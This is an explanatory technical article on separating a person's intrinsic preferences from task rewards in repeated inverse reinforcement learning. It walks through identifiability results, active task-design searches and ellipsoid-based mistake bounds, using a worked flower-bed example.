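# Separating Intrinsic Human Preferences from Task Rewards

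## What are intrinsic preferences and task rewards, and why separate them?

In research on machines that learn goals by watching people, a person's *intrinsic preferences* are the concerns they bring to every task, such as safety, courtesy or comfort. A *task reward* is what a particular task adds to these, such as points for parking a car. Both shape what the person does, but the usual methods explain that behaviour with a single reward. This causes no problem while the machine repeats the task it watched, but it carries the old goal into new tasks, where only the person's intrinsic preferences still apply.

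The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An *environment* consists of the possible situations (the *states*), the *actions* available in them, the probability of starting in each state, the rules by which actions lead from state to state (the *dynamics*), and a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less. An environment does not include a reward. Adding a reward, which assigns a number to each state, turns the environment into a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step decisions. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its *value* is the expected total of the discounted rewards it collects, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible value.

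Most of the theory writes value in a second form. Follow a policy and record what share of the discounted time it spends in each state. This list of shares is the policy's *occupancy vector*, η, and its entry for a state s is

η(s) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum, over steps t = 1, 2, 3, …, of γ^(t−1) for every step spent in s.

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If Y is the list of rewards, one per state, and value carries the same factor, then

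value = Y · η,

that is, each state's reward times its share of the time, summed over the states. Suppose a walker spends one step on the road and every later step in a café, with γ = 0.9. The road's share is 0.1 and the café's is 0.9. If the road has reward −1 and the café 2, the walk has value −0.1 + 1.8 = 1.7.

This form is useful because η depends only on the environment and the policy, while Y depends only on what somebody wants. Each policy in an environment has an occupancy vector, and the best policy is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with Y. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the same identity with *features*, which are measured properties of a state, such as having just hit another car or being in the middle lane. The reward is then a weighted sum of features, and a policy's value is the dot product of the weights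 and the discounted feature totals that the policy produces.

A designer usually supplies the reward, which can be hard. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, a slight liking for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe that they could weight each of these correctly. Demonstrating the task is easier, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour instead. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

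Abbeel and Ng justify inferring a reward, rather than just copying actions, by noting that the whole field presupposes the reward to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But a reward learned from one drive to the airport includes both the driver's wish to spare pedestrians, which applies to every trip, and the goal of reaching the airport, which applies only to this one. An undivided reward doesn't show which is which.

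### The model

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning for AI Safety*, put the mark in. A task, in their definition, is a pair (E, R): an environment E and a task reward R. In every task the person maximises the total reward

Y = θ* + R,

where θ* stands for the person's intrinsic preferences and stays the same throughout. R may change from task to task, and so may the dynamics and the starting distribution. The states, the actions and the discount factor do not change. IRL over such a sequence of tasks is *repeated IRL*.

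In this model, the learner knows everything about the task, both E and R. All it knows about θ* is a set of candidates that contains it and a bound on its size. The person cannot communicate θ* directly but can judge how well the learner behaves in a task and can demonstrate the best behaviour. As Amin and colleagues remark, the problem they study would not arise if the learner knew θ*. The learner would add R to θ* to obtain Y, and then plan.

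Since θ* is a list with one number per state, a concern like courtesy has to enter as the worth of particular states, for instance the state in which one's car blocks somebody's door. And since value is a dot product, it splits along with the reward:

Y · η = θ* · η + R · η.

Each policy gets one score for the task and another for everything else the person cares about, and the person's choice depends only on the sum. Human concerns may not add up this way. The person's intrinsic preferences, θ*, are unrelated to "intrinsic motivation" in other reinforcement-learning work, which refers to bonuses that a designer gives the machine for curiosity or exploration.

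### Why a missing θ* is a safety problem

Amin and colleagues illustrate the split with a working day in which a person gets coffee, drives to work and deals with colleagues. Each activity has its own goal, but throughout the day the person also aims to stay healthy and solvent and to avoid violating moral or legal principles. People don't usually add "without stealing it" to the goal of getting coffee.

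Suppose a machine has only the task reward, R, which gives points for parking a car. A machine that maximises R may park very well but box in the neighbouring cars, because R doesn't account for them. R describes parking adequately but leaves out some of what the owner wants, a gap researchers call *reward misspecification*.

Amin and colleagues point out that detailed goals take a lot of tedious work to write, while short, abstract ones leave room for behaviour nobody wanted, which can make AI unsafe. In their model, the person wants θ* + R, but the designer writes only R. The missing part, θ*, is assumed to be the same in every task, so a learner has to work it out only once, while a designer who patches each reward by hand must start over with every new task.

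Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had reached a similar idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by considering accidents. They argue that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. A penalty for breaking the vase fixes that case, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and a designer may not be able to list everything the robot could damage. If the objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, the robot is indifferent to the rest and may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain in the task. They suggest learning a penalty for side effects across many tasks, with parameters separate from those for the task itself, because side effects may be more similar across tasks than goals are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They offered this as a preliminary idea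 and did not test it. θ* is broader than this penalty, since it can include things the person likes as well as damage to avoid.

Amin and colleagues address a narrow safety problem, how a machine generalises from one task to the next, and set aside whose reward should count and which tasks the machine should watch. They count the tasks in which the machine surprises the person with a policy clearly worse than the person's own. If the person can inspect a policy before it runs, a surprise requires no more from them than a demonstration. But when the machine has to act before anyone can judge the policy, the surprise may already be an accident, so a low count is less reassuring.

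### A flower bed on the way

The cost of mixing the two parts shows up in a small example with made-up numbers. A person on foot can cut across a flower bed or walk round it. Crossing costs the person 7, whatever the errand. Going round takes 3 minutes longer, and the cost of a minute depends on the errand: 1 for coffee, 5 for urgent medicine. So the 7 belongs to θ*, and the price of a minute belongs to R. (The example ignores discounting, so that costs simply add.)

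The person takes the detour on the coffee run, where its penalty of 3 is less than 7, but crosses on the medicine run, where the penalty is 15.

A learner could infer the coffee run's reward correctly, with a penalty of 7 for crossing the bed and 1 for each minute. If it used this whole reward on the medicine run, it would give the detour a penalty of 3 and go round. The detour's actual penalty there is 15, so the person would be 8 worse off than if the learner had crossed the bed. Copying the behaviour from the coffee run would lead to the same mistake, because that behaviour was also to go round. A learner that keeps only the penalty for the bed, and takes the penalty for a minute from the new task, compares 15 with 7 and crosses.

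A learner with only the task reward makes the opposite error, as the machine that parks the car does. It assigns no penalty to the flower bed and crosses it even for coffee, which leaves the person with a loss of 7 instead of 3.

| Reward the learner uses | Coffee run | Medicine run |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | crosses, loses 4 | crosses, loses 0 |
| Whole coffee reward, carried over | goes round, loses 0 | goes round, loses 8 |
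| The 7, plus the current task reward | goes round, loses 0 | crosses, loses 0 |

A learner that carries over the whole coffee reward and adds the new task reward on top can choose the wrong route. It still chooses correctly on the medicine run, where it calculates a penalty of 6 per minute and 18 for the detour. But suppose a third errand, posting a letter, has a penalty of 2 per minute. The detour's penalty is then 6, and the person takes it. The learner adds the coffee run's penalty of 1 per minute, which gives 3 per minute and 9 for the detour, so it crosses and ends up 1 worse off. To transfer correctly, a learner has to remove the old task reward before adding the new one, and it can only do that if it has kept the task reward separate from the person's intrinsic preferences.

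The example gives the learner the figure 7, but one coffee run shows only that the penalty for the bed is at least 3. Finding how many tasks it takes to narrow that down requires proofs.

### Three ways to model several tasks

One way to describe a person's preferences across several tasks is to learn a separate reward for each task. This can fit any behaviour, but nothing learned from one task carries over to the next. After a hundred coffee runs, the learner still doesn't know how bad it is to cross a flower bed on a medicine run until it sees a demonstration. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) mentions less extreme earlier methods, which learn a prior over reward functions or a family of rewards with a hidden variable for the task. It differs from these in aiming for the desired behaviour to carry over to a new task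 without further adaptation.

At the other extreme is *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the forerunner of the 2017 paper. A learner watches the same agent in several environments, and a single unknown reward has to explain all of the agent's behavior. This suits the paper's examples, a psychologist who puts a mouse through different mazes and a vehicle operator who drives over different terrain, because the surroundings change but the purpose seems to stay the same.

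No single reward predicts the person's choices on both errands. The paths are the same on both, so the environment is the same. Going round the flower bed for coffee implies that crossing it is at least as bad as losing 3 minutes, and crossing it for medicine implies that it is at most as bad. Only a reward that leaves the person exactly indifferent between the routes satisfies both, and such a reward predicts neither choice. A modeller could keep a single reward by making "is fetching medicine" part of the state. But then every combination of place and purpose needs its own number, and the learner can't apply what it found out about the flower bed on a coffee run to a medicine run unless a further assumption, such as Y = θ* + R, ties the numbers together.

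Splitting the reward into a shared part and a task part lets the learner reuse the shared part in each new task and replace only the task part. The single reward of Amin and Singh is the special case in which the task reward R is zero in every task. With d states and n tasks, the learner must learn n × d numbers if each task has a separate reward, but only d if there is a single reward. The split also requires d numbers if the learner already knows every R. If the task rewards are unknown too, it requires (n + 1) × d, which is more than separate rewards require, so the split can help only if something restricts the task rewards.

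The separation therefore depends heavily on R being known. Glazer and colleagues, who use the same sum and call the shared part a "common-sense reward", defend this assumption with the example of a household robot. They argue that computer vision can check without much difficulty whether the rubbish is out or the floor mopped. The shared part is more complex because the robot has to move about safely, handle delicate things with care, save electricity, and close cupboard doors. The assumption is plausible for whether a task is done, but less so for how much the task matters. In the flower-bed example, a camera could confirm that the medicine has arrived, but it couldn't record how much a minute is worth, which determines the route.

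The same split appears in robotics software. *Assistive Gym* (2019), a physics simulator for robots that help people with daily care, combines a reward for task success with a human-preference reward unified across tasks, which covers preferences such as not wanting the robot to press hard on one's body. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024) uses that simulator for feeding, drinking and scratching an itch, and weights the preferences differently for different types of user. The simulator differs from Amin and colleagues' formulation in having on-off switches that determine which preferences count in each task. Its shared part is therefore a list of preferences from which each task selects, which is looser than a θ* that is the same in every task.

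## How many tasks must a learner observe to identify intrinsic preferences?

A penalty of 4 or 4,000 for crossing the flower bed fits the coffee run as well as the true value of 7, and watching the same errand again doesn't narrow the range. How quickly other errands narrow it depends mostly on who chooses them. A learner that can choose the tasks itself needs very few, and under strong assumptions that number doesn't grow with the number of states.

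### Why one task is not enough

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person follows the policy π. Let P_a be the same table for somebody who takes action a everywhere, and I the identity matrix. Then π is optimal for a reward Y exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

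(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ Y ≥ 0.

The right-hand part, (I − γP_π)⁻¹Y, gives the discounted reward the person collects by following π from each state. Multiplying it by P_π averages it over the states that the policy's next action may lead to, and multiplying it by P_a does the same for action a. So the condition compares following π with taking a once and then returning to π. If no such single departure increases the discounted reward, π is optimal.

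Suppose a park has only a bench and a fountain, and from either one a visitor can stay or walk to the other. The visitor always walks to the fountain and stays there. For this policy, the whole condition reduces to

Y(fountain) ≥ Y(bench).

Rewards of 0 for the bench and 1 for the fountain satisfy it. So do 0 and 100, or −5 and −4, or 0 and 0.

The last pair is an example of a general problem. The zero reward fits any behaviour in any environment, because if Y is zero in every state, the left side of the condition is zero whatever the policy. Intuitively, someone who wants nothing has no reason to choose one action over another. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, describes such solutions as "just silly", but they still satisfy the condition.

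Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. It selects a reward under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards. The rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the rule as well as on the person. Two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can imply different actions in a new task.

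When the task reward R is known, the zero solution is θ = −R. It describes a person whose intrinsic preferences exactly cancel the task reward, so their total reward is zero and any behaviour is optimal. Observing a single task can therefore never rule it out. In a second task with a different reward R′, the same θ gives a total reward of R′ − R. This is generally not constant, so the person's behaviour in the second task can rule out θ = −R.

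### Which ambiguities matter

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a reward. *Representational unidentifiability* covers differences between rewards that never affect behaviour, such as whether one counts in dollars or cents. It also covers the zero reward, which is consistent with any behaviour. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed so far. More observation can remove only the experimental kind.

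They illustrate it with a maze in which an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The agent may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a second square, y, which it collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through y. Its behaviour in this maze is the same in both cases. The agent's path in another maze reveals that y is rewarding, and a third maze reveals that the agent prefers y to x if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

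Amin and Singh therefore redefine identifying a reward as finding any reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one in every environment. They make an exception for an agent whose true reward is the same in all states. Such an agent may behave exactly like one with real preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would sometimes mistake an agent with preferences for an indifferent one.

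### What a known task reward adds

How much a learner can find out depends on what counts as "the same behaviour", which the two papers by Amin, Singh and Jiang define differently. The 2016 paper has no task reward, and it calls two rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Amin and Singh prove that this happens exactly when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, with four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent because subtracting 1 from each entry of the first and dividing by 3 gives the second.

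Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test. Two candidates for the intrinsic preferences, θ and θ′, are equivalent only if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies for every environment and every task reward R. In that case, multiples drop out. Their Proposition 1 states that the candidates are equivalent if and only if

θ(s) − θ′(s) = c for every state s,

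where c is a single constant.

Knowing the task reward R gives the learner a unit of measurement. Suppose one walker has a penalty of 7 for crossing the flower bed and 1 for each minute of walking, and another has penalties of 14 and 2. Both take the same route on every walk, so a learner that knows none of these penalties can't tell the walkers apart. But if the learner knows that the penalty is 1 per minute on this errand, it can distinguish a bed penalty of 7 from one of 14 by watching whether the walker takes a 10-minute detour. A walker with a penalty of 7 crosses the bed, and one with a penalty of 14 goes round.

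The proof is short. Suppose first that θ and θ′ differ by the constant c. The entries of an occupancy vector add up to 1, so switching from one candidate to the other changes the value of every policy by the same amount, c, and leaves their ranking as it was. (This relies on tasks that go on forever. If one policy could end the task sooner than another, a bonus for every step would favour the slower one.)

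For the other direction, suppose that θ − θ′ is not constant. If the task reward is R = −θ′, a person with preferences θ′ has a total reward of zero and is indifferent between all policies. A person with preferences θ has a total reward of θ − θ′, which is lower in some state i than in some other state j. In an environment where a person in state i can either stay or move to j, and nobody can leave j, staying in i is optimal for the person with θ′ but not for the one with θ, so the two candidates are not equivalent.

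The difference between the two results matters for separating θ* from R. A learner that knows θ* only up to a multiple can plan correctly in any new environment that has no task reward. But it can't add θ* to a new R, because it doesn't know whether to count the flower bed as 0.7, 7 or 70. For repeated IRL, the learner needs the scale of θ* as well as its relative values, and it can learn the scale only by watching the person trade off their own concerns against a task reward it already knows. If it is wrong about R, it will get the scale of θ* wrong too.

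Amin and colleagues handle the leftover constant by setting the intrinsic reward of one reference state to zero and measuring the rewards of all other states relative to it.

### A search on every state at once

If the learner can choose both the environment and the task reward, it can measure θ* by repeated halving. This result, Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper, assumes that every entry of θ* lies between −1 and 1 and that the reference state has zero reward.

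The learner uses the same environment for every task and changes only the task reward R, which it always sets to zero in the reference state. The person can't leave the reference state. In every other state, one action keeps them where they are and the other takes them to the reference state. They are equally likely to start in any state except the reference state.

In a state s, the person can either stay and collect θ*(s) + R(s) at every step, or leave and collect zero. An optimal person stays only if θ*(s) + R(s) ≥ 0 and leaves only if it is ≤ 0. The occupancy vector counts time from the first move onwards, so its entry for s is positive if the person stays and zero if they leave at once. Each demonstration therefore shows whether θ*(s) is above or below −R(s).

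The learner sets −R(s) to the midpoint of the range still possible for θ*(s), so each demonstration halves that range. Since a demonstration covers every state, the learner can search in all states at once, choosing R(s) separately for each.

Here is how the search goes for two states, one with a true intrinsic reward of 0.3 and the other with −0.6:

| Demonstration | State worth 0.3 | Range left | State worth −0.6 | Range left |
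|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R = 0, stays | [0, 1] | R = 0, leaves | [−1, 0] |
| 2 | R = −0.5, leaves | [0, 0.5] | R = 0.5, leaves | [−1, −0.5] |
| 3 | R = −0.25, stays | [0.25, 0.5] | R = 0.75, stays | [−0.75, −0.5] |
| 4 | R = −0.375, leaves | [0.25, 0.375] | R = 0.625, stays | [−0.625, −0.5] |

The starting range has width 2 and shrinks to 2/2ⁿ after n demonstrations, so a learner that guesses the midpoint is off by at most 1/2ⁿ. An accuracy of 0.1 therefore takes four demonstrations, 0.01 takes seven, and 0.001 takes ten. To reach accuracy ε, the learner needs log₂(1/ε) demonstrations, rounded up, which is the O(log(1/ε)) in the theorem.

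This accuracy carries over to new tasks. If every entry of the estimate is within ε of θ*, a learner that plans with the estimate plus the new R falls short of the person's best policy by at most 2ε. This is because the shortfall is at most the dot product of the estimate's error and the difference between the occupancy vectors of the two policies, whose entries differ by at most 2 in total. So after four demonstrations, the learner loses at most 0.125 in any later task.

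The number of states doesn't appear in the count, but the learner still needs more data when there are more states. A demonstration in this theorem is the complete occupancy vector, which includes a choice for every state. With 1,001 states, four demonstrations contain 4,000 choices. A person who walks through the environment once shows only one of these choices, because they start in one state and then either stay there or go to the reference state. If each demonstration were a single walk, the learner would need 4,000 walks.

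The environment is also artificial. In the parking example, a driver would have to compare leaving the car across a neighbour's door indefinitely with being moved to some standard situation. The learner would vary the points for each option.

### The flower bed again

The same search works for the flower bed, where the learner can vary the task reward more naturally by choosing the errand. From the coffee and medicine runs, where the detours carry penalties of 3 and 15, the learner can already infer that the penalty for crossing is in the range [3, 15].

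The midpoint is 9, so the learner picks an errand with a penalty of 3 per minute, which gives the three-minute detour a penalty of 9. The person crosses, which narrows the range to [3, 9]. The next midpoint is 6, which is the detour's penalty when the person goes to post a letter. They take the detour, so the range becomes [6, 9]. On an errand where the detour's penalty is 7.5, they cross, which narrows the range to [6, 7.5].

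After five errands, the learner can guess 6.75 and be wrong by at most 0.75. It may still choose the wrong route when the detour is nearly as bad as crossing the bed, but then the mistake does little harm. For instance, if the detour has a penalty of 6.9, the learner crosses the bed and the person is 0.1 worse off.

The learner would have learned much less from badly chosen errands. A detour with a penalty of 2 or 20 gives it no information, because in each case every value in [3, 15] predicts the same route.

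### Searching without a task reward

Amin and Singh had already shown in 2016 that a learner can identify a reward by changing only the dynamics. They had no task reward to measure against, so they used the agent's own best and worst states as the two ends of the scale.

The learner first finds the best and worst states. To find the best, it pairs up the candidate states in each experiment and lets the agent choose one from each pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, so about log₂ d experiments are enough for d states. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.

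The learner then offers the agent a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay, or it can take an action that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. It cannot leave either of those states once it arrives. If the agent stays, its current state is worth at least as much as the gamble. The learner can adjust α separately for each state, so it can search all of them at once, as in Theorem 1. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, a state's reward is 1 − α at the α where the agent is indifferent between staying and gambling.

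The method takes O(log(d/ε)) experiments. For d = 100 states and an accuracy of ε = 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, it takes at most 17: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and three rounds of gambles.

Amin and colleagues remark that a slightly more complex version of their proof covers the case where R is always zero, and they refer to these gambles. But the result is weaker in one respect, because the gambles show where each state falls between the worst and the best but not how far apart those two are in the units of a future task. To learn that distance, the learner still has to see at least one choice that involves a known R.

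### When the learner can only choose from a menu

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that a learner could impose any dynamics at all. A psychologist can put up walls in a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to the opposite one. So they also consider a learner that chooses from a fixed set of environments and may try only a limited number of them.

The rewards that fit all observations so far form a region in a space with one dimension per state. Ng and Russell's condition consists of linear inequalities, so each observation cuts the region along flat boundaries. Amin and Singh want the learner to make the region's volume as small as possible. Their algorithm is *greedy*, meaning it looks only one step ahead. For each available environment, it calculates the least volume that an observation there could remove, then picks the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest.

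Looking only one step ahead comes with a guarantee here, though it can go badly wrong in other problems. The guarantee holds because the volume removed is *submodular*, a form of diminishing returns in which an experiment removes at least as much volume when the learner runs it early as when it runs it late. Any reward that an experiment rules out late was still in the region earlier, so the experiment would have ruled it out then too.

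Suppose the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove a volume OPT with n experiments. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy learner removes a volume within ε of OPT after n × ln(OPT/ε) experiments, where ε is now an amount of volume. To get within 0.1% of OPT, it needs at most about seven times as many experiments as the best strategy.

Volume is hard to interpret when there are many states, though. Halving the possible range for each of 100 states leaves only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the original volume. To be sure of coming close to a strategy that achieves this, the greedy learner would need a tolerance of about 1/2¹⁰⁰, which would raise the factor of seven to about 70. A small volume also doesn't guarantee that every state's reward is known, since the region could be thin in most directions and still long in one.

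Amin and Singh tested the algorithm in simulation. They used a 10-by-10 grid in which the learner could build walls to make mazes. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the other 94 had none. The discount factor was 0.8. The learner saw the agent's full policy in each maze and estimated the reward of all 100 squares. Amin and Singh measured the error on the worst-estimated square, averaged over 20 simulations.

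The experiment compared the greedy learner with two learners that drew their mazes at random. One placed each wall with probability one half. The other used a more varied distribution, in which some rows and columns had many walls and others few. The single-maze baseline was the best result from trying several settings of Ng and Russell's selection rule on each of 100 generated mazes.

| Learner | Mazes observed | Error on the worst square |
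|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Better of the two random learners | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

An error above 5 means that even with the best single maze, the learner's estimate for some square was off by more than half of the largest reward. An error of 0.97 is much better but still too large for the learner to tell a square worth 1 from a square worth nothing, which it can do at 0.27. The random learners also seemed to stop improving, and Amin and Singh suggest this may be because typical random mazes provided no more information.

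The learner in this test only approximated the greedy choice, because computing it exactly is infeasible. On each round, it compared 10 sampled mazes using 1,000 sampled rewards. At the end, it still needed Ng and Russell's rule to pick one reward from the region. When that rule penalized large rewards too heavily, the estimate was zero everywhere, so the "silly" solution remained a practical problem even after many mazes.

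Behaviour without a task reward can't reveal the scale of the rewards. The learner had an upper limit of 10 on all rewards, and one square had exactly that reward. This limit presumably set the scale, as a known R does in the 2017 model.

Other work also lets the learner choose environments. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a learner picks mazes in which an expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. By combining the demonstrations, it recovers the positions of all the goals and most of the lava. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims the first algorithms of this kind with guarantees on the number of samples needed to learn a reward that transfers. The claim to be first seems to conflict with Amin and Singh's bound from ten years earlier. The likely explanation is that Amin and Singh count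 complete policies from an agent that never errs, whereas the newer work models experts who choose with some randomness. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, analyses what such experts reveal.

### Is the learner just asking for a price?

Singh himself objected in a 2017 talk that that year's method in effect requires people to say what they would pay, although he and his colleagues meant it for people who can't state their reward.

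The table of four demonstrations supports his claim. In the last one, the person is in a state with a task reward of −0.375 and has to decide whether to stay. They should stay only if the state is worth at least 0.375 to them, so their choice shows whether it is. Economists have long measured preferences in a similar way, by asking people whether they would pay a given price for something. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their search uses similar techniques, but point out that their learner only observes behaviour and can't ask questions.

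That reply works better for some tasks than for others. A walker who goes around the flower bed on the way to the post box, but cuts across it when carrying urgent medicine, never has to think of the number 7. Abbeel and Ng were in much the same position, since they could drive well but couldn't put weights on what they cared about. The search requires only choices, which can be easier to make than stating a number.

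But the proof requires more than everyday choices. The learner must be able to set the task reward to any number in any state, and the person must care about that reward to exactly the stated degree. Points on a screen may not matter to them. Money would, but then the learner really is asking them to put a price on their preferences. As the search narrows, each choice also comes nearer to the person's point of indifference, where people are probably least sure of what they want. To find θ*(s) to within 0.001, the learner needs the person to choose correctly between options that differ by a few thousandths.

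Neither the 2016 nor the 2017 paper includes a test with people, so we don't know how well the search would work with real choices. Errands that people already run avoid much of the problem, because the stakes are real and the person already cares about them. But the learner can't choose those errands and may have to wait a long time for one that falls between 6 and 7.5.

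## How often will a learner err when it does not choose its tasks?

A learner that does not choose its tasks may never receive the ones that would reveal θ*. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes it makes can still be limited, however long it works. This holds for any sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary picks to cause mistakes.

In each round, a task (E, R) arrives and the learner proposes a policy. The person judges how far that policy falls short of their own best one:

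loss = (θ* + R) · (η* − η),

where η* is the occupancy vector of the person's best policy and η that of the learner's. If the loss is at most ε, the person does nothing. If it is larger, the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates η*.

A learner can behave well without knowing θ*. If every task is the same coffee run, it can copy the person's route after one demonstration and never err again. It errs only when a new task depends on something it doesn't yet know about θ*, and it learns something about θ* from the demonstration that follows.

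### Policies as points

In effect, a task gives the learner a list of occupancy vectors x, one per policy, and the learner must pick the best one for θ* + R. Amin and colleagues call this a *linear bandit*, a choice among options whose values are a linear function of their measured properties. The dimension d is one less than the number of states, because the reference state's reward is zero by convention.

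With 11 states and two actions there are 2,048 policies, but the limit on mistakes depends only on d, which is 10. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, so learning from a driver with ten concerns is no harder on a road with a million states than on one with a thousand. The conversion divides the feature totals by d to keep them in range, so with ten features, a tolerance of 0.1 in the original units becomes 0.01.

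### The ellipsoid algorithm

The learner keeps a region of candidates for θ* in the shape of an ellipsoid, a ball stretched or squashed along some directions. At the start, every entry of θ* may be anywhere between −1 and 1. These candidates form a cube, and the smallest ellipsoid around it is a ball of radius √d. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. When a task arrives, the learner uses the ellipsoid's centre, c, as its estimate of θ* and proposes the best policy for c + R.
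2. If the person accepts the policy, the ellipsoid stays as it is.
3. If the person demonstrates x* in place of the learner's x, the learner keeps only the candidates θ with (θ − c) · (x* − x) ≥ 0. This cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre.
4. The learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and uses its centre from then on.

With a single unknown, the ellipsoid is just an interval. The coffee and medicine runs left the flower bed's penalty in the range [3, 15], and its true value is 7. Suppose that a loss above 0.5 counts as a mistake and that three more errands arrive:

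| Detour's penalty | Learner's estimate for the bed | Learner | Person | Loss | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 9 | goes round | crosses | 1.1 | [3, 9] |
| 6.3 | 6 | crosses | goes round | 0.7 | [6, 9] |
| 7.2 | 7.5 | goes round | crosses | 0.2 | [6, 9] |

On the third errand the learner takes the wrong route, but the loss is too small for the person to step in. The learner now chooses wrongly about this bed only when the detour's penalty is between 7 and 7.5, and the person then loses at most 0.5. Its estimate stays permanently off by 0.5.

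The algorithm also wastes some information. On the first errand, the person crossed the bed to avoid a detour with a penalty of 8.1, so the bed's penalty can't be more than that. But the algorithm cuts the range at its centre, 9, which makes the proof simpler.

### Why the mistakes run out

When the learner makes a mistake, the person's policy beats the learner's by more than ε:

(θ* + R) · (x* − x) > ε.

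The learner chose x because it was the best option for c + R, so

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R:

(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

So θ* is always in the half that the learner keeps.

The candidates close to θ* survive too. If a cut removes a candidate θ, then (θ − c) · (x* − x) < 0. (The paper prints θ + c here, which is a slip.) Subtracting this from the previous line gives

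(θ* − θ) · (x* − x) > ε.

The absolute values of the entries of x* − x add up to at most 2, so θ must differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. No cut therefore removes a candidate whose entries are all within ε/2 of those of θ*. Even if θ* is in a corner of the starting cube, the surviving candidates include a cube with sides of ε/2, which contains a ball of radius ε/4.

The ellipsoid's volume therefore can't fall below the volume of that ball. It starts as a ball of radius √d, which is (4√d/ε)^d times as large. By a standard result from linear programming, each cut, together with the new ellipsoid drawn after it, multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). After M mistakes, this gives

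M / (2(d+1)) ≤ d · ln(4√d/ε),

and so M ≤ 2d(d+1) · ln(4√d/ε).

With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes for d = 10 and about 121,000 for d = 100. The tolerance matters much less than the number of dimensions. Tightening ε to 0.01 with d = 10 raises the limit only to about 1,571. A learner that designs its own tasks needs four demonstrations to find θ* to within 0.1.

The limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen or how bad they are. A learner could work for years without a mistake and then make one in an unfamiliar task. In the first task, when c is zero everywhere, a mistake can cause a loss of as much as 2, 20 times the tolerance.

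### How few mistakes are possible

Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm makes at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. They imagine an adversary that draws each entry of θ* at random between −1 and 1 and then tests one state at a time. In each task, the person starts in the reference state and can either stay there, which is worth 0, or move permanently to a state j, which is worth θ*(j) + R(j).

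At first R is zero, so the learner has to guess whether θ*(j) is positive and is wrong half the time. After going through all d states, the adversary changes R so that each state's total reward is again equally likely to be positive or negative, given what the demonstrations have revealed. Each pass causes about d/2 mistakes and halves the range of possible values for each θ*(j). The adversary can continue until the range is so narrow that a wrong guess falls short of the best choice by less than ε. With the constants from the proof, the learner makes at least 5 mistakes on average for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and at least 50 for d = 100.

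The factor d arises because the adversary reveals only one state per task, whereas each demonstration in the halving search covers every state.

### Cutting through the centroid

The large gap between 5 and 1,065 is mostly due to the way the algorithm redraws the ellipsoid. A cut through the centre removes half the volume, but the new ellipsoid around the remaining half adds most of it back. The guaranteed net reduction in volume per mistake is only about 4.4% for d = 10 and 0.5% for d = 100.

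A learner can avoid this loss by keeping the exact region that remains after each cut and using its centroid, or centre of gravity, as the estimate. By Grünbaum's theorem, any cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Each mistake therefore removes at least that fraction of the remaining volume, whatever the number of dimensions.

The rest of the proof still works, since it doesn't depend on the region's shape. The region starts as a cube with sides of 2 and always contains a cube with sides of ε/2. So (1 − 1/e)^M ≥ (ε/4)^d, which gives

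M ≤ 2.2 · d · ln(4/ε), approximately.

This limit is 80 mistakes for d = 10 and about 800 for d = 100. It grows at the same rate as the lower bound, so any improvement can be at most a constant factor.

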